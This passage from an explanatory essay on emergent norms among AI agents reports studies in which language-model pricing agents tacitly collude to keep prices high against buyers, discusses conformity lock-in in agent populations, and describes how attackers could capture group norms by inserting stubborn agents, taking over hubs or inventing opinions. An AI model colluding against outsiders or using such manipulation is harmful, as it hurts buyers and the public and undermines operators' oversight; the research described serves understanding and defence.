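Tennenholtz also proved that some games have no stable law, whatever minimum payoff the designer sets. Suppose a warehouse has two aisles, and an inspection robot wants to be in the same aisle as a contractor's robot, which wants to avoid it. Whichever aisle the law assigns each robot, one of them gains by moving. Letting the robots use either aisle doesn't help if all the payoffs differ, because one aisle then guarantees a higher payoff than the other.

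Even when stable laws exist, finding one is NP-complete. It becomes much easier if the designer considers only laws that prescribe a single action for each agent, but this excludes laws like the one against C and D. It is also easier if one agent has far fewer actions than the other.

Allowing only stable laws can greatly reduce the agents' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a law that requires cooperation is not stable, because an agent that defects against an obedient partner gets 4 instead of 3. The only stable law requires both to defect, which they would do anyway, so each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. A designer who wants cooperation has to change the payoffs. If every defection were fined 2, an agent that defected against an obedient partner would get 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the cooperative law would be stable.

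Stability also depends only on the agents' own payoffs. A law can suit both agents and give neither a reason to break it while harming someone outside the game.

### Two sellers who never speak

Pricing shows how this can happen without any law. Suppose two sellers' agents each set a high or a low price in every period.

| | Second seller: high price | Second seller: low price |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller: high price** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
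| **First seller: low price** | 15, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the agents meet only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both charge the low price and earn 5.

If they meet repeatedly, each can make its price depend on what the other did before. Suppose both charge the high price until one undercuts, after which both charge the low price forever. Let *δ* be the weight that an agent gives to the next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if

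10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 15 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

The left side is the value of earning 10 in every period, and the right side is the value of earning 15 once and 5 in every later period. The condition simplifies to *δ* ≥ ½, so the high-price norm holds if the next period's profit counts at least half as much as this period's. Undercutting gains 5 once and costs 5 in every later period. With *δ* = ½, those later losses are worth 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 and so on, or 5 in total, which equals the gain.

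The threat of a short price war can be enough to deter undercutting. With *δ* = 0.9, a two-period price war costs the undercutter 8.55, more than it gained, while a one-period war costs 4.5, slightly less than it gained. Agents that change prices every hour have little reason to discount the next hour's profit, so they could easily meet the condition.

But both agents must be patient. If one has a *δ* of 0.4, its future losses are worth only 3.33, and it will undercut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a model of repeated pricing and similarly predicts that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain.

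Each agent in the example follows its instructions, and the two have made no agreement. The table does not include buyers. If they buy the same amount at either price, the sellers' extra profit of 10 per period comes entirely from them.

The calculation shows that a high-price norm can last, but not that agents will reach it. Charging the low price in every period is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the agents are.

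### Programs that learned to punish undercutting

The pricing algorithms mentioned earlier, which punished undercutting with price wars, developed such a norm on their own. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built them with Q-learning. In this method, a program keeps a table estimating how much each price will earn in the long run, given recent prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and then updates the estimate for the price it chose. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate, and had no instruction to collude.

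In markets with two sellers, the programs usually settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level (which maximises the sellers' joint profit) but well above the competitive one. After a price war, prices gradually returned to their earlier level. With three or four sellers, there was less collusion, but still a substantial amount.

The price wars matter because high prices alone do not prove that a norm exists. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), learning programs restricted output, which raises prices, especially when they had no memory of past actions. Programs without a memory can't punish rivals for what they did earlier, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that these programs had failed to learn the best strategy.

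Q-learning was too slow to be an obvious danger in practice. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, although prices started to rise much earlier. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need more than eleven years to get through 100,000 periods.

Language models do not have this limitation, because they need no training in the particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language-model agents in the same kind of market and told them to maximise long-term profit. The agents could see past prices and their own sales, but were not told how demand worked. They quickly raised prices above the competitive level.

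A small change in the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose. One prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text from other runs that advised against starting a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that concern about price wars was part of the cause. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, set to "high" reasoning.

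### The same instruction, different markets

Real sellers may use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared markets of four sellers that ran on the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. All the agents had the same instruction to maximise long-run profit. Each combination ran 20 times, for 200 periods each.

In the table, profit is 0 at the competitive level and 100 at the monopoly level. Buyers' benefit is 100 at the competitive level and 0 at the monopoly level. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

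| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72 | −19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24 | 76 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15 | −11 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2.08 | 92 | −1 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 94 |

Instead of falling through competition, the GPT-5 nano agents' prices drifted so high that many buyers left, which hurt both sellers and buyers. Prices also settled badly in four of the 20 Gemini markets, where they stayed at 3.00, every Gemini agent's opening price. The sellers there earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A group of agents can therefore settle on a price that works against its own goals as well as the designer's.

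It is less clear how much punishment helped keep prices high. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents only 18 per cent. Prices may have stayed high mostly because these agents stopped changing them. By contrast, the agents in Fish and colleagues' study tended to respond to a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several periods, which is consistent with a norm enforced by punishment.

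The agents that kept prices high also did not necessarily profit most. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The lower price gave the DeepSeek sellers clearly higher profits. In this case, a regulator looking for the sellers that led prices up would find the ones that profited less.

These rankings apply to small models and a single prompt, and they will soon be out of date. Most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets could be due to chance, although the market with one model of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average unmixed one.

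Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices depend on how a seller sets up its agent as well as on the model. In one of their markets, the goods were identical and the cheapest seller got all the sales. Most conventional learning programs end up charging little more than cost in this setting. Language-model agents that set a price every period and saw the full price history, including rivals' prices, left buyers only 15 per cent of the gains from trade. When agents saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, buyers kept 95 per cent.

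Bichler and colleagues tested these features by changing them one at a time in a market with slightly different goods. Hiding rivals' prices roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. They ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely between runs when they changed what agents could see.

Hiding rivals' prices from agents does not reliably keep prices down. In another run, an agent that could not see its rival's price competed against one that could. The agent without that information still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and prices stayed well above cost. A company that tested only the model and its prompt could miss this, because the outcome also depends on what the agents can see and which agents they compete against.

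### When cooperation is the problem

Outside pricing, researchers usually hope that agents will cooperate. One common test is the donor game, in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the giver loses. All the agents do better if everyone gives, but each agent keeps more by giving nothing.

Vallinder and Hughes (2025) let strategies in this game evolve. As Anagnou and Salge describe it, each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence. After twelve rounds, the better-scoring half survived, and newcomers read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, giving increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, declined among GPT-4o agents, and often collapsed among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

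Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had agents play a public-goods game, in which contributions to a common pot benefit everyone but each agent earns more by keeping its own money. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less than some conventional models. They may have been better at working out that free-riding is more profitable, though the result does not establish this.

All these models are now old, and newer pricing results suggest that more reasoning does not reliably stop sellers from cooperating. In a run by Bichler and colleagues, two GPT-5.6 Terra agents with reasoning turned off almost always charged the maximum price and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, one agent took 96 per cent of the profit, but the price stayed nearly as high, so buyers gained little.

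A tendency to cooperate can therefore help or harm, depending on whether it affects anyone outside the group. The donor game has no outsiders, so giving benefits everyone involved. In a market, sellers that avoid undercutting one another keep prices high for buyers. A developer who selected models for high cooperation scores might also be selecting for higher prices, although nobody has yet tested whether models with high cooperation scores also keep prices high.

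### Agreement that leaves people out

In the pricing examples, the aim at risk is easy to state, but in other systems the people behind the agents may disagree about what the aim is. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that agents have to satisfy three demands that can conflict: the goal of their task, the preferences of their users, and broader human values.

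In one example, agents for a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a commercial logistics company must work together to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. They negotiate over airspace, routes and supplies under time pressure. All share the task of delivering aid effectively, but the humanitarian organisation wants it to go where need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Human values add further requirements, such as protecting life and avoiding bias.

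Suppose the agents agree that each government's aircraft will serve its own citizens first and that the company will use the cheapest routes. They might complete the task by delivering a large amount of aid, and every party might accept the compromise as better than further delay. But badly injured people in a remote valley, who need help most but are citizens of neither country, could still get nothing.

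Carichon and colleagues conclude that designers should treat the three demands together, because meeting one can hide a failure to meet another. Theirs is a position paper, and the earthquake is an illustration rather than an experiment. They leave open how to settle the conflict, but recognise that there may be no solution that satisfies everyone and suggest considering *Pareto-optimal* solutions, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

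That criterion rules out wasteful outcomes but not unfair ones. In the market for identical goods that Bichler and colleagues studied, the total gain is the same at any permitted price, so every division of it is Pareto-optimal, including the one that leaves buyers with 15 per cent. Someone still has to judge which division is acceptable, and that means choosing norms by human values.

### A hypothetical welfare system

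Agents could also harm people through an informal rule that no organisation chose. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a hypothetical welfare state in which agents apply for benefits for citizens, while the authorities' agents assess claims and look for fraud.

In one scenario, an authority's agent labels a citizen "high risk", partly because of where the citizen lives. It passes the label to other authorities without the data behind it. Their agents were trained on similar data, so they reach similar conclusions, and each appears to confirm the others. Citizens labeled high risk then face more checks and delays. Some stop applying for help, and the system treats the fall in applications as a fall in need. The label ends up working as a low citizen score across the authorities, although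 nobody set out to score citizens.

The checks can also seem to justify the label. Suppose 5 per cent of claims in each of two neighbourhoods contain an error. If agents check 400 claims in the first and 100 in the second, they will find about 20 errors in the first and 5 in the second. Anyone who counts only the errors will think the first neighbourhood is four times as bad, and may order even more checks there.

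Darius and colleagues base part of this scenario on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods and could pass its risk reports to other agencies. But SyRI was not a group of interacting agents, and Darius and colleagues knew of no welfare state that used such groups. The case supports the early steps of the scenario better than the later ones, in which agents develop and enforce shared standards.

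The harm might not require a norm. If the authorities' agents agree only because they learned from the same data, they share an error that none of them enforces, and better data might be enough to correct it. But if agents also penalised those that approved "high-risk" claims, an agent with better data would still have a reason to go along with the others.

### Are badly specified incentives to blame?

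One could reply that all these cases have an ordinary explanation. The sellers' agents were told to earn profit, and they did. In the welfare scenario, Darius and colleagues say that agents typically optimise a narrow measure such as efficiency or fraud detection, and that fairness is rarely a firm requirement. Refusing help to a vulnerable person then counts as a saving. On this view, designers should fix the incentives, and the fact that agents form norms adds nothing new.

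The pricing example supports part of this. Suppose the marketplace operator charged a seller 6 for each period in which it set the high price. Two high-price sellers would then earn 4 each, less than the 5 they could earn at low prices, so they would no longer benefit from the norm. Changing the rules of the market could have a similar effect. But the operator would need to know which prices are too high, which may be hard if it does not know the sellers' costs.

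Incentives made high prices possible, but whether sellers reached them depended partly on the models they ran on and the information they received. The agents in Lee's experiment had the same instruction and faced the same demand, yet sellers running on Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly, while those running on DeepSeek captured 24 per cent. Bichler and colleagues roughly halved the price rise by changing only what agents could see.

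Whether an agent's incentives are wrong also depends on whose wishes they are judged against. A seller that tells its agent to maximise profit may have specified exactly what it wants. The operator and the buyers want something else, but they do not write the agent's instructions. In the earthquake example, even a perfect specification of each user's wishes would leave the users in conflict.

Stating the missing aim may not be enough either. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of preventing collusion between pairs of agents that chose how much to sell. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

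The worked example suggests one reason a rule alone might fail. A law that requires low prices is stable by Tennenholtz's definition, because a seller that raises its price alone earns 2 instead of 5. But the definition covers only one agent breaking the law in a single encounter. If both sellers break the law and keep their prices high, each earns 10, and in a daily market they can reach that outcome without communicating.

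## Can a settled norm be changed, and by whom?

Once sellers' agents have settled on high prices, a seller that cuts its price alone may only start a price war. Similarly, an agent that departs alone from any settled norm, good or bad, usually loses by it, and this protects the norm. But if several agents depart from the norm together, and persist even when they lose by it, they can change what is best for the rest. The critical mass is the share of such committed agents needed to move the whole group to another norm.

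In the corridor with the smoother floor on the left, robots that keep right will switch once just over a third of the others keep left. The building's owner could therefore move a group of 30 from right to left by reprogramming a critical mass of ten robots, a third of the group, to always keep left. Moving the group from left to right would take 20 robots, or two thirds.

These robots can see what everyone does. Agents that judge the group from a few interactions may misjudge it, and a smaller share of agents can then be enough to change the norm.

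### A quarter of the group

Estimates of the critical mass in human groups have ranged from 10 per cent, in simulations of language, to nearly 40 per cent, in observational work on gender conventions. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured it directly. The researchers recruited 194 people online to play the naming game for money in ten groups of 20 to 30. Each pair of players tried to type the same name for a pictured face. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

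In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and the old name survived. By the end, only 6 per cent of the other members, on average, used the new one. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and the majority adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name succeeded.

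In the model that Centola and colleagues used, a quarter of the group is enough to change the norm even when both names pay equally well, because people choose the name that would have paid best in the meetings they remember. Someone who could see the whole group would switch only if at least half of it used the new name.

Suppose people remember 12 meetings, and everyone except the confederates still uses the old name. If 15 per cent of the group are confederates, about one person in 1,500 will have met the new name in more than half of those meetings, compared with about one in 70 if 25 per cent are. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which leads others to switch. In the model, the tipping point for large groups is 24.3 per cent. It is lower when people have short memories, because a small sample is more likely to be unrepresentative, but it stays well below half even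 when they remember more than 100 meetings.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. Their participants had no attachment to a name they had just agreed on, whereas people may resist changes to customs they care about. In the model, a bias towards the established convention raised the critical mass only slightly, but the researchers did not test this in the experiment.

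### Why weak conventions fall more easily

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test on language models that played the naming game with two letters. Every agent started with a memory full of successful meetings in which both players had used the same letter. They then added committed agents that always used the other letter.

The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2, which is a majority. It also depended on which letter the group had started with. Ashery and colleagues use "strong convention" for the letter that new groups tend to settle on and "weak convention" for the other. Overturning the strong convention took more committed agents. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak one without any committed agents.

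The difference comes from how often agents depart from the established letter. Under the strong convention, agents soon build up memories that make them stick to it, even after a failed meeting. They remain more willing to try the alternative under the weak convention. A few committed agents can then start a change, because the agents they meet switch more easily and then influence others.

Ashery and colleagues also describe this using *basins of attraction*. A convention's basin is the set of states from which the group will drift towards it. In the corridor, keeping left has the larger basin. A group on the weak convention is closer to the edge of its basin, so a smaller push moves it out.

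An intervention that falls short of the critical mass can be worse than none. The committed agents keep using their letter and most of the others keep using the old one, so meetings between the two groups fail.

The range from 2 to 67 per cent also reflects differences between the tests. Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and shorter memories lower the critical mass in Centola and colleagues' model. In tests of the other three language models, minorities had only 30 rounds to overturn a convention, so some that failed might have succeeded with more time. A critical mass is therefore meaningful only together with the time allowed for the change.

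### Well-connected agents count for more

In both experiments, any member could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, instead placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, where each could meet only the agents it was linked to. The agents chose between two words using lookup tables from four language models, the method Flint and colleagues had used for large groups.

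On the most unequal network, a few agents, called hubs, had far more links than the rest. The median critical mass there was 3 per cent when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they occupied random positions and 35 per cent when they occupied the least connected ones. For most of the models, groups on networks were easier to tip than well-mixed groups, in which any agent could meet any other. A developer who tests only well-mixed groups may therefore overestimate how secure a norm is.

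The three percentages correspond to similar shares of the network's connections, despite being very different shares of its agents. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents had about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so committed agents in the top 3 per cent of positions hold roughly 18 per cent of all link ends. At the bottom, where most agents have only four links, 35 per cent of agents hold about 17 per cent. With random placement, 16 per cent of agents hold about 16 per cent. This calculation is rough because the critical masses are medians over several models and word pairs, but it suggests that the outcome depends on how often other agents meet the committed ones rather than on how many committed agents there are.

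Network structure may matter less when agents judge facts than when they earn points for matching each other. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small language models changed their confidence in a claim after reading another agent's view, then used the results to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. A standard measure of how well connected the network was explained almost none of the variation in where the groups ended up. Each model's own drift and the wording of the messages mattered far more. Because the connectivity measure describes the network as a whole, committed agents could still have more influence at hubs.

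### How conformity can trap a group

If committed agents change a norm and then leave, whether the change lasts depends on how strongly each remaining agent follows the others. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency to follow others in nine language models, using 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects from gun control to cats and dogs.

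Their groups usually had 50 agents, each holding opinion A or opinion B. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and stated which opinion it supported. It had no memory of earlier steps and earned nothing for agreeing. For almost all models and pairs, a single formula described the agents' choices well:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

The symbols have the following meanings:

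- *m* is the balance of opinion in the group, the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B. It runs from −1, when all hold B, to 1, when all hold A.
- *P*(*m*) is the probability that an agent chooses A when it sees that balance.
- *β* is the strength of conformity. At zero, agents choose at random, and the larger it is, the more sharply they follow the majority.
- *h* is the model's own lean, which is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B.
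- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals zero at zero.

For example, take a model with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, in which agents lean moderately towards A. In an evenly divided group, *m* is 0, and an agent chooses A with a probability of 69 per cent. If 90 per cent of the group hold B, *m* is −0.8, and the probability falls to 8 per cent because the pressure to conform outweighs the agent's lean towards A.

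A group can get stuck on B if such choices keep reproducing a majority for B. Choices with probability *P*(*m*) produce an average balance of 2*P*(*m*) − 1, so the balance stays the same when

*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]

On a graph with *m* along the bottom, the left side of this equation is a straight diagonal and the right side is an S-curve. If conformity is strong and the lean towards A is weak, they cross three times. The outer crossings are stable majorities, one for A and one for B, and the middle crossing is a dividing point. A group on one side of it moves towards A, and a group on the other side moves towards B.

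A stronger lean towards A shifts the S-curve to the left. The majority for B and the dividing point then move closer together until they merge and disappear. At that moment, the curve only touches the diagonal, so its slope there must be 1. The slope of the curve where it meets the diagonal is *β*(1 − *m*²). Setting this equal to 1 gives

*m* = −√(1 − 1/*β*)

which has a solution other than zero only if *β* is greater than 1. Rearranging the balance equation gives *h* = artanh(*m*)/*β* − *m*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Inserting the value of *m* yields the largest lean at which a group can still get stuck:

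*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*))/*β*

For *β* = 2, this is 0.71 − 0.88/2, or about 0.27. The model in the example has a lean of 0.2, which is lower, so its groups can get stuck. If more than about 71 per cent of the agents start with B, about 94 per cent will end up holding B, even though each would probably reject it in an evenly divided group. If fewer start with B, about 99 per cent will end up holding A. With a lean of 0.3, the group would move to A from any starting point.

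The formula ignores chance, which can eventually free a small group, though this may take a very long time.

### How many opinions can get stuck?

De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary on 20 randomly chosen pairs of opinions per model, starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the opinion the model disfavoured. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups kept that opinion from those where they went back to the favoured one.

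Groups running on Gemma 3 27B usually settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided. When 90 per cent started with "biological sex classification", almost every group kept it. Groups running on the same model always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels". More than 60 per cent of the pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

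Which pairs count as vulnerable depends on the test, and rewording the prompt could add or remove a pair. Conformity tended to stay the same or increase in larger groups, while the lean weakened, so a trial with a few agents may underestimate the risk. Larger models mostly conformed more than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced in only one of three families.

De Marzo and colleagues call a trapped group "misaligned" but, like Flint and colleagues, they measure only departure from the models' own preferences, not from human values. If a model's preference were harmful, a group stuck on the opposite opinion would be better than one that followed it.

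### A temporary push with a lasting effect

Suppose that 50 agents with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2 have settled on A, and someone adds stubborn agents that always state B. According to the theory, about 20 stubborn agents are enough to switch the group to B. The original agents stay with B after the stubborn ones leave, even though they don't remember them, because each sees a list on which almost everyone now holds B.

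This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. Two groups with the same members and the same rules can hold opposite opinions because different agents once passed through them. Returning a group to its earlier opinion can take a much smaller push than moving it away did. In this example, about three stubborn agents that always state A would return the group to A, because the model already leans that way. The advantage therefore goes to whoever wants the opinion the model leans toward, whether that is the designer or an attacker.

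In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 that had settled on an opinion about gender self-identification. The group adopted the opposite opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. When the team added and removed stubborn agents gradually, groups switched opinion close to the predicted points. The researchers report that stubborn agents can sometimes change a group's opinion when they make up less than 10 per cent of it, but the 35 agents in the gender self-identification experiment made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group.

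Such changes do not always last. Magistrali and Shani (*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, August 2026) used a different set-up and found that groups moved back towards their earlier behaviour once the pressure on them ended.

### What might decide between lock-in and recovery

The formula offers one possible explanation for the difference. If *β* is 1 or less, or if the agents' lean is strong enough, a group has only one stable state and must return to it, whatever happened before. Agents with good evidence about a case may have a stronger lean than agents that know only what the others think. If so, lock-in should be more common on matters of taste or convention than on questions with a checkable answer.

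How much of the group an agent can see may also matter. Suppose that agents prefer neither option and follow the majority of those they see. If an agent sees only one other, its chance of choosing A equals A's share of the group. If it sees three others, its chance of choosing A changes one and a half times as fast as A's share when the group is evenly divided. If it sees everyone, it switches as soon as the majority changes. Showing agents a full list of opinions, as De Marzo and colleagues did, may therefore make lock-in more likely than letting them meet a few others.

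Real conversations may not follow the formula. It assumes that an agent becomes more likely to choose an opinion as more others hold it, but Dhayalkar found that models sometimes moved away from another agent's position. If so, committed agents could drive others further from the norm they promote. The wording of a message also changed its effect, whereas the formula includes only the number of agents who hold each opinion.

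Measurement can reduce these uncertainties. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure*, Andreoni and colleagues showed in 2021 that measurable features of a human population can predict its tipping point. A developer can similarly estimate *β* and *h* before deploying a group of agents, by showing them different majorities and recording their choices. The agents would need to have the same prompts and information in these tests as they will have in deployment.

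### How designers use committed agents

Designers can use the same effect to promote a norm they want. Franks, Griffiths and Jhumka (2012), in *Manipulating convention emergence using influencer agents*, propose adding a small number of agents that stick to a chosen convention. These influencer agents have no more authority than any other agent, but the others adopt their convention because they benefit from coordinating with them. This suits systems whose agents have different owners, since the designer does not have to alter anyone else's software.

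A norm is easiest to influence before it has formed. Haynes and colleagues report Sen and Airiau's finding that four agents with a fixed choice almost always decided which of two options a group of 3,000 adopted. Franks and colleagues tested a harder task, in which agents had to agree on the meanings of words and had about ten billion possible vocabularies to choose from. A relatively small share of influencer agents still led groups to agree on better vocabularies.

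Replacing an established convention takes more effort. In *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) simulated 1,000 agents that chose among ten options and learned from their own payoffs. After 5,000 steps, when a convention had taken hold, the researchers made some of its best-connected followers use the second most popular option instead.

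On networks with a few large hubs, 20 such agents only weakened the old convention, while 40, or 4 per cent of the group, replaced it. Forty could also replace it on networks of tight clusters, but complete success took about 70. On random networks, which lack large hubs, the number was about 100.

Even an intervention that involves enough agents can fail if it ends too soon. When the 40 agents on the hub network returned to normal after 500 steps, the old convention quickly recovered, although a few agents kept the new one. An intervention of 1,000 steps made the change permanent. Clustered networks needed 1,500 steps, probably because agents inside a cluster mostly meet others that still follow the old convention.

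Marchant and colleagues measured the resources needed to change a norm by multiplying the number of agents by the number of steps. Using more agents reduced this total because the change took far fewer steps, though the reductions shrank as the number of agents grew. If the designer pays once for each agent and nothing afterwards, the cheapest choice is the smallest number of agents that works.

A designer may know that a convention is bad without knowing what should replace it. Marchant and colleagues therefore also tried agents that each used one of the seven least popular options. It took 100 of these agents on the hub network and 200 on the clustered one to make the old convention collapse. A new convention then emerged, but it differed from run to run and nobody could predict which it would be. Removing the agents after the collapse helped the new convention spread, because their scattered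 choices had been holding it back. A designer can therefore remove a norm without choosing its successor, but cannot be sure that the successor will be better.

### Can access rules tell correction from capture?

None of these methods depends on who uses them. Franks and colleagues define an influencer as an agent that "any interested party" inserts, and they warn that malicious or faulty agents can spread poor conventions in the same way. Haynes and colleagues recount that in Franks and colleagues' experiments, a few influencers with bad vocabularies could prevent the group from agreeing on a useful one. Centola and colleagues cite research arguing that the Chinese government has attempted something similar with people, giving small groups incentives to join discussions on the social network Weibo anonymously and shift them towards national pride.

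A group whose norms are easy to correct is therefore also easy for outsiders to manipulate. If 2 per cent of agents can change a norm, its designer can repair it with little effort, but almost anyone else can break it. If the change takes 67 per cent, outsiders will struggle to make it, but so will a designer who discovers that the norm is harmful. Making all norms harder to change would therefore protect harmful ones too.

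Access rules could make a settled norm easier for some parties to change than for others. The simplest rule limits how many agents one owner may enter. If a group of 10,000 has a critical mass of 16 per cent, an attacker needs 1,600 agents. With a limit of ten per owner, it would have to recruit or invent 160 owners. But entry rules do not stop an attacker from winning over agents already inside. Marchant and colleagues treat inserting an agent as equivalent to paying an existing one to change its behaviour, and hacking an existing agent would have the same effect.

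Rules about which positions agents may hold can give the designer a larger advantage over outsiders. On Passaro and colleagues' most unequal network, a designer who controls the hubs would need about 3 per cent of the agents to correct the norm, while outsiders confined to the least connected positions would need about 35 per cent to capture it. But an attacker who takes over those few hubs gains the designer's power. A network without hubs would avoid this risk but also remove the designer's advantage.

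Limits on positions do little if agents can make themselves more visible in other ways. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more can have the influence of a much larger group. An attacker could also invent opinions and show them to an agent. A platform could counter both tactics by verifying who holds each opinion and counting each agent once, however often it posts.

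Monitoring can also provide some protection. A short attack may leave no lasting change, so an operator who notices one early can stop it by removing the agents responsible. Once the group has switched to a new norm, removing those agents may not reverse the change, and the operator will need to push the group back toward the old norm.

Another approach is to separate the right to change a norm from the ability to influence behaviour, as Hart's rule of change does for laws. One system that Haynes and colleagues review lets agents propose norms and adopts the most common proposal if a majority votes for it. Another can let agents adjust a rule to local conditions without changing the underlying rule. A committed quarter of the group cannot win a majority vote alone, but if the other agents conform, it may be able to shift their opinions before the vote, and the result will then look legitimate.

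An official procedure would let the operator change norms openly and treat any undeclared campaign of committed agents as suspicious. But this could also silence members with good reasons to object. *Disobedience as a mechanism of change* points out that sometimes the norm is wrong rather than the agent that violates it. Haynes and colleagues cite abolitionists and suffragettes as small groups that changed the norms of their time. A filter that detects only persistent deviation would have excluded these groups.

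The same work on disobedience raises the "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that complex organisations tend to come under the control of a few people. Reserving hubs or rule changes for a marketplace operator would give it that kind of control. If the operator earns a commission on every sale, it might use that control to keep prices high while a group of buyers' agents tries to bring them down.

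## How can a designer steer norms that agents form themselves?

Haynes and colleagues divide "engineering the emergence of norms" into three steps. The designer, such as a marketplace operator, detects that a norm is forming, evaluates whether it does more good than harm, and then encourages or discourages it. The designer has to keep repeating these steps, because agents may stop complying with a useful norm, and a change in circumstances may make it useless.

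### Noticing that a norm is forming

An unwritten norm is visible only as a pattern in what agents do. Haynes and colleagues illustrate how to detect norms using the example of a park where people must keep off the grass. A visitor can learn this by stepping on the grass and being punished, by reading a sign, by seeing someone else punished, or by noticing that nobody walks there. Researchers developed software versions of these methods for agents joining an existing group. Haynes and colleagues expect the methods to work for norms that are still forming too, and a designer could assign special monitoring agents to detect them.

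Punishment is a strong clue but often a rare one, since a law-abiding group seldom punishes anyone. It may also come long after the violation, or take a form that an observer doesn't recognise. A method by Oren and Meneguzzi does without it. Their program infers where an agent is trying to go, works out the possible routes and looks for any that agents consistently avoid. If nobody takes one of five roads, a norm may forbid it. (The road may also be flooded, so the designer still has to check that other agents are the reason.)

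These methods require an observer to see only its neighbours. A designer with records of the whole system can also track an overall figure, such as the average price in a market. A rise in that price shows that something has changed, but not which agents caused it. The designer can also describe a pattern as a sequence of individual actions and search the records for it. For example, a search for "one seller cuts its price, and another cuts its own within the hour" might reveal punishment for undercutting. This method identifies the agents involved, but it finds only patterns that someone thought to describe. It could also miss a high-price norm that works well, because sellers that never undercut each other don't provoke the price cuts it searches for.

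Detection leaves agents free to act as they like, though it may reduce their privacy. It can also fail because no single observer sees enough. As of 2017, Haynes and colleagues knew of no research in which agents combined their observations to identify a norm that each saw only in part.

### Judging whether the norm helps

An emergent norm has no stated purpose to judge it against, as an imposed norm does, so the designer needs another measure and must decide whose benefit it should capture. In a file-sharing network, the designer can ask whether a norm speeds up sharing and discourages free-riding. In a market, sellers, buyers and the operator may judge the same norm differently. Haynes and colleagues doubt that an overall judgement means anything when a group has no agreed goals, and suggest that such a group would have to vote or use some other collective procedure.

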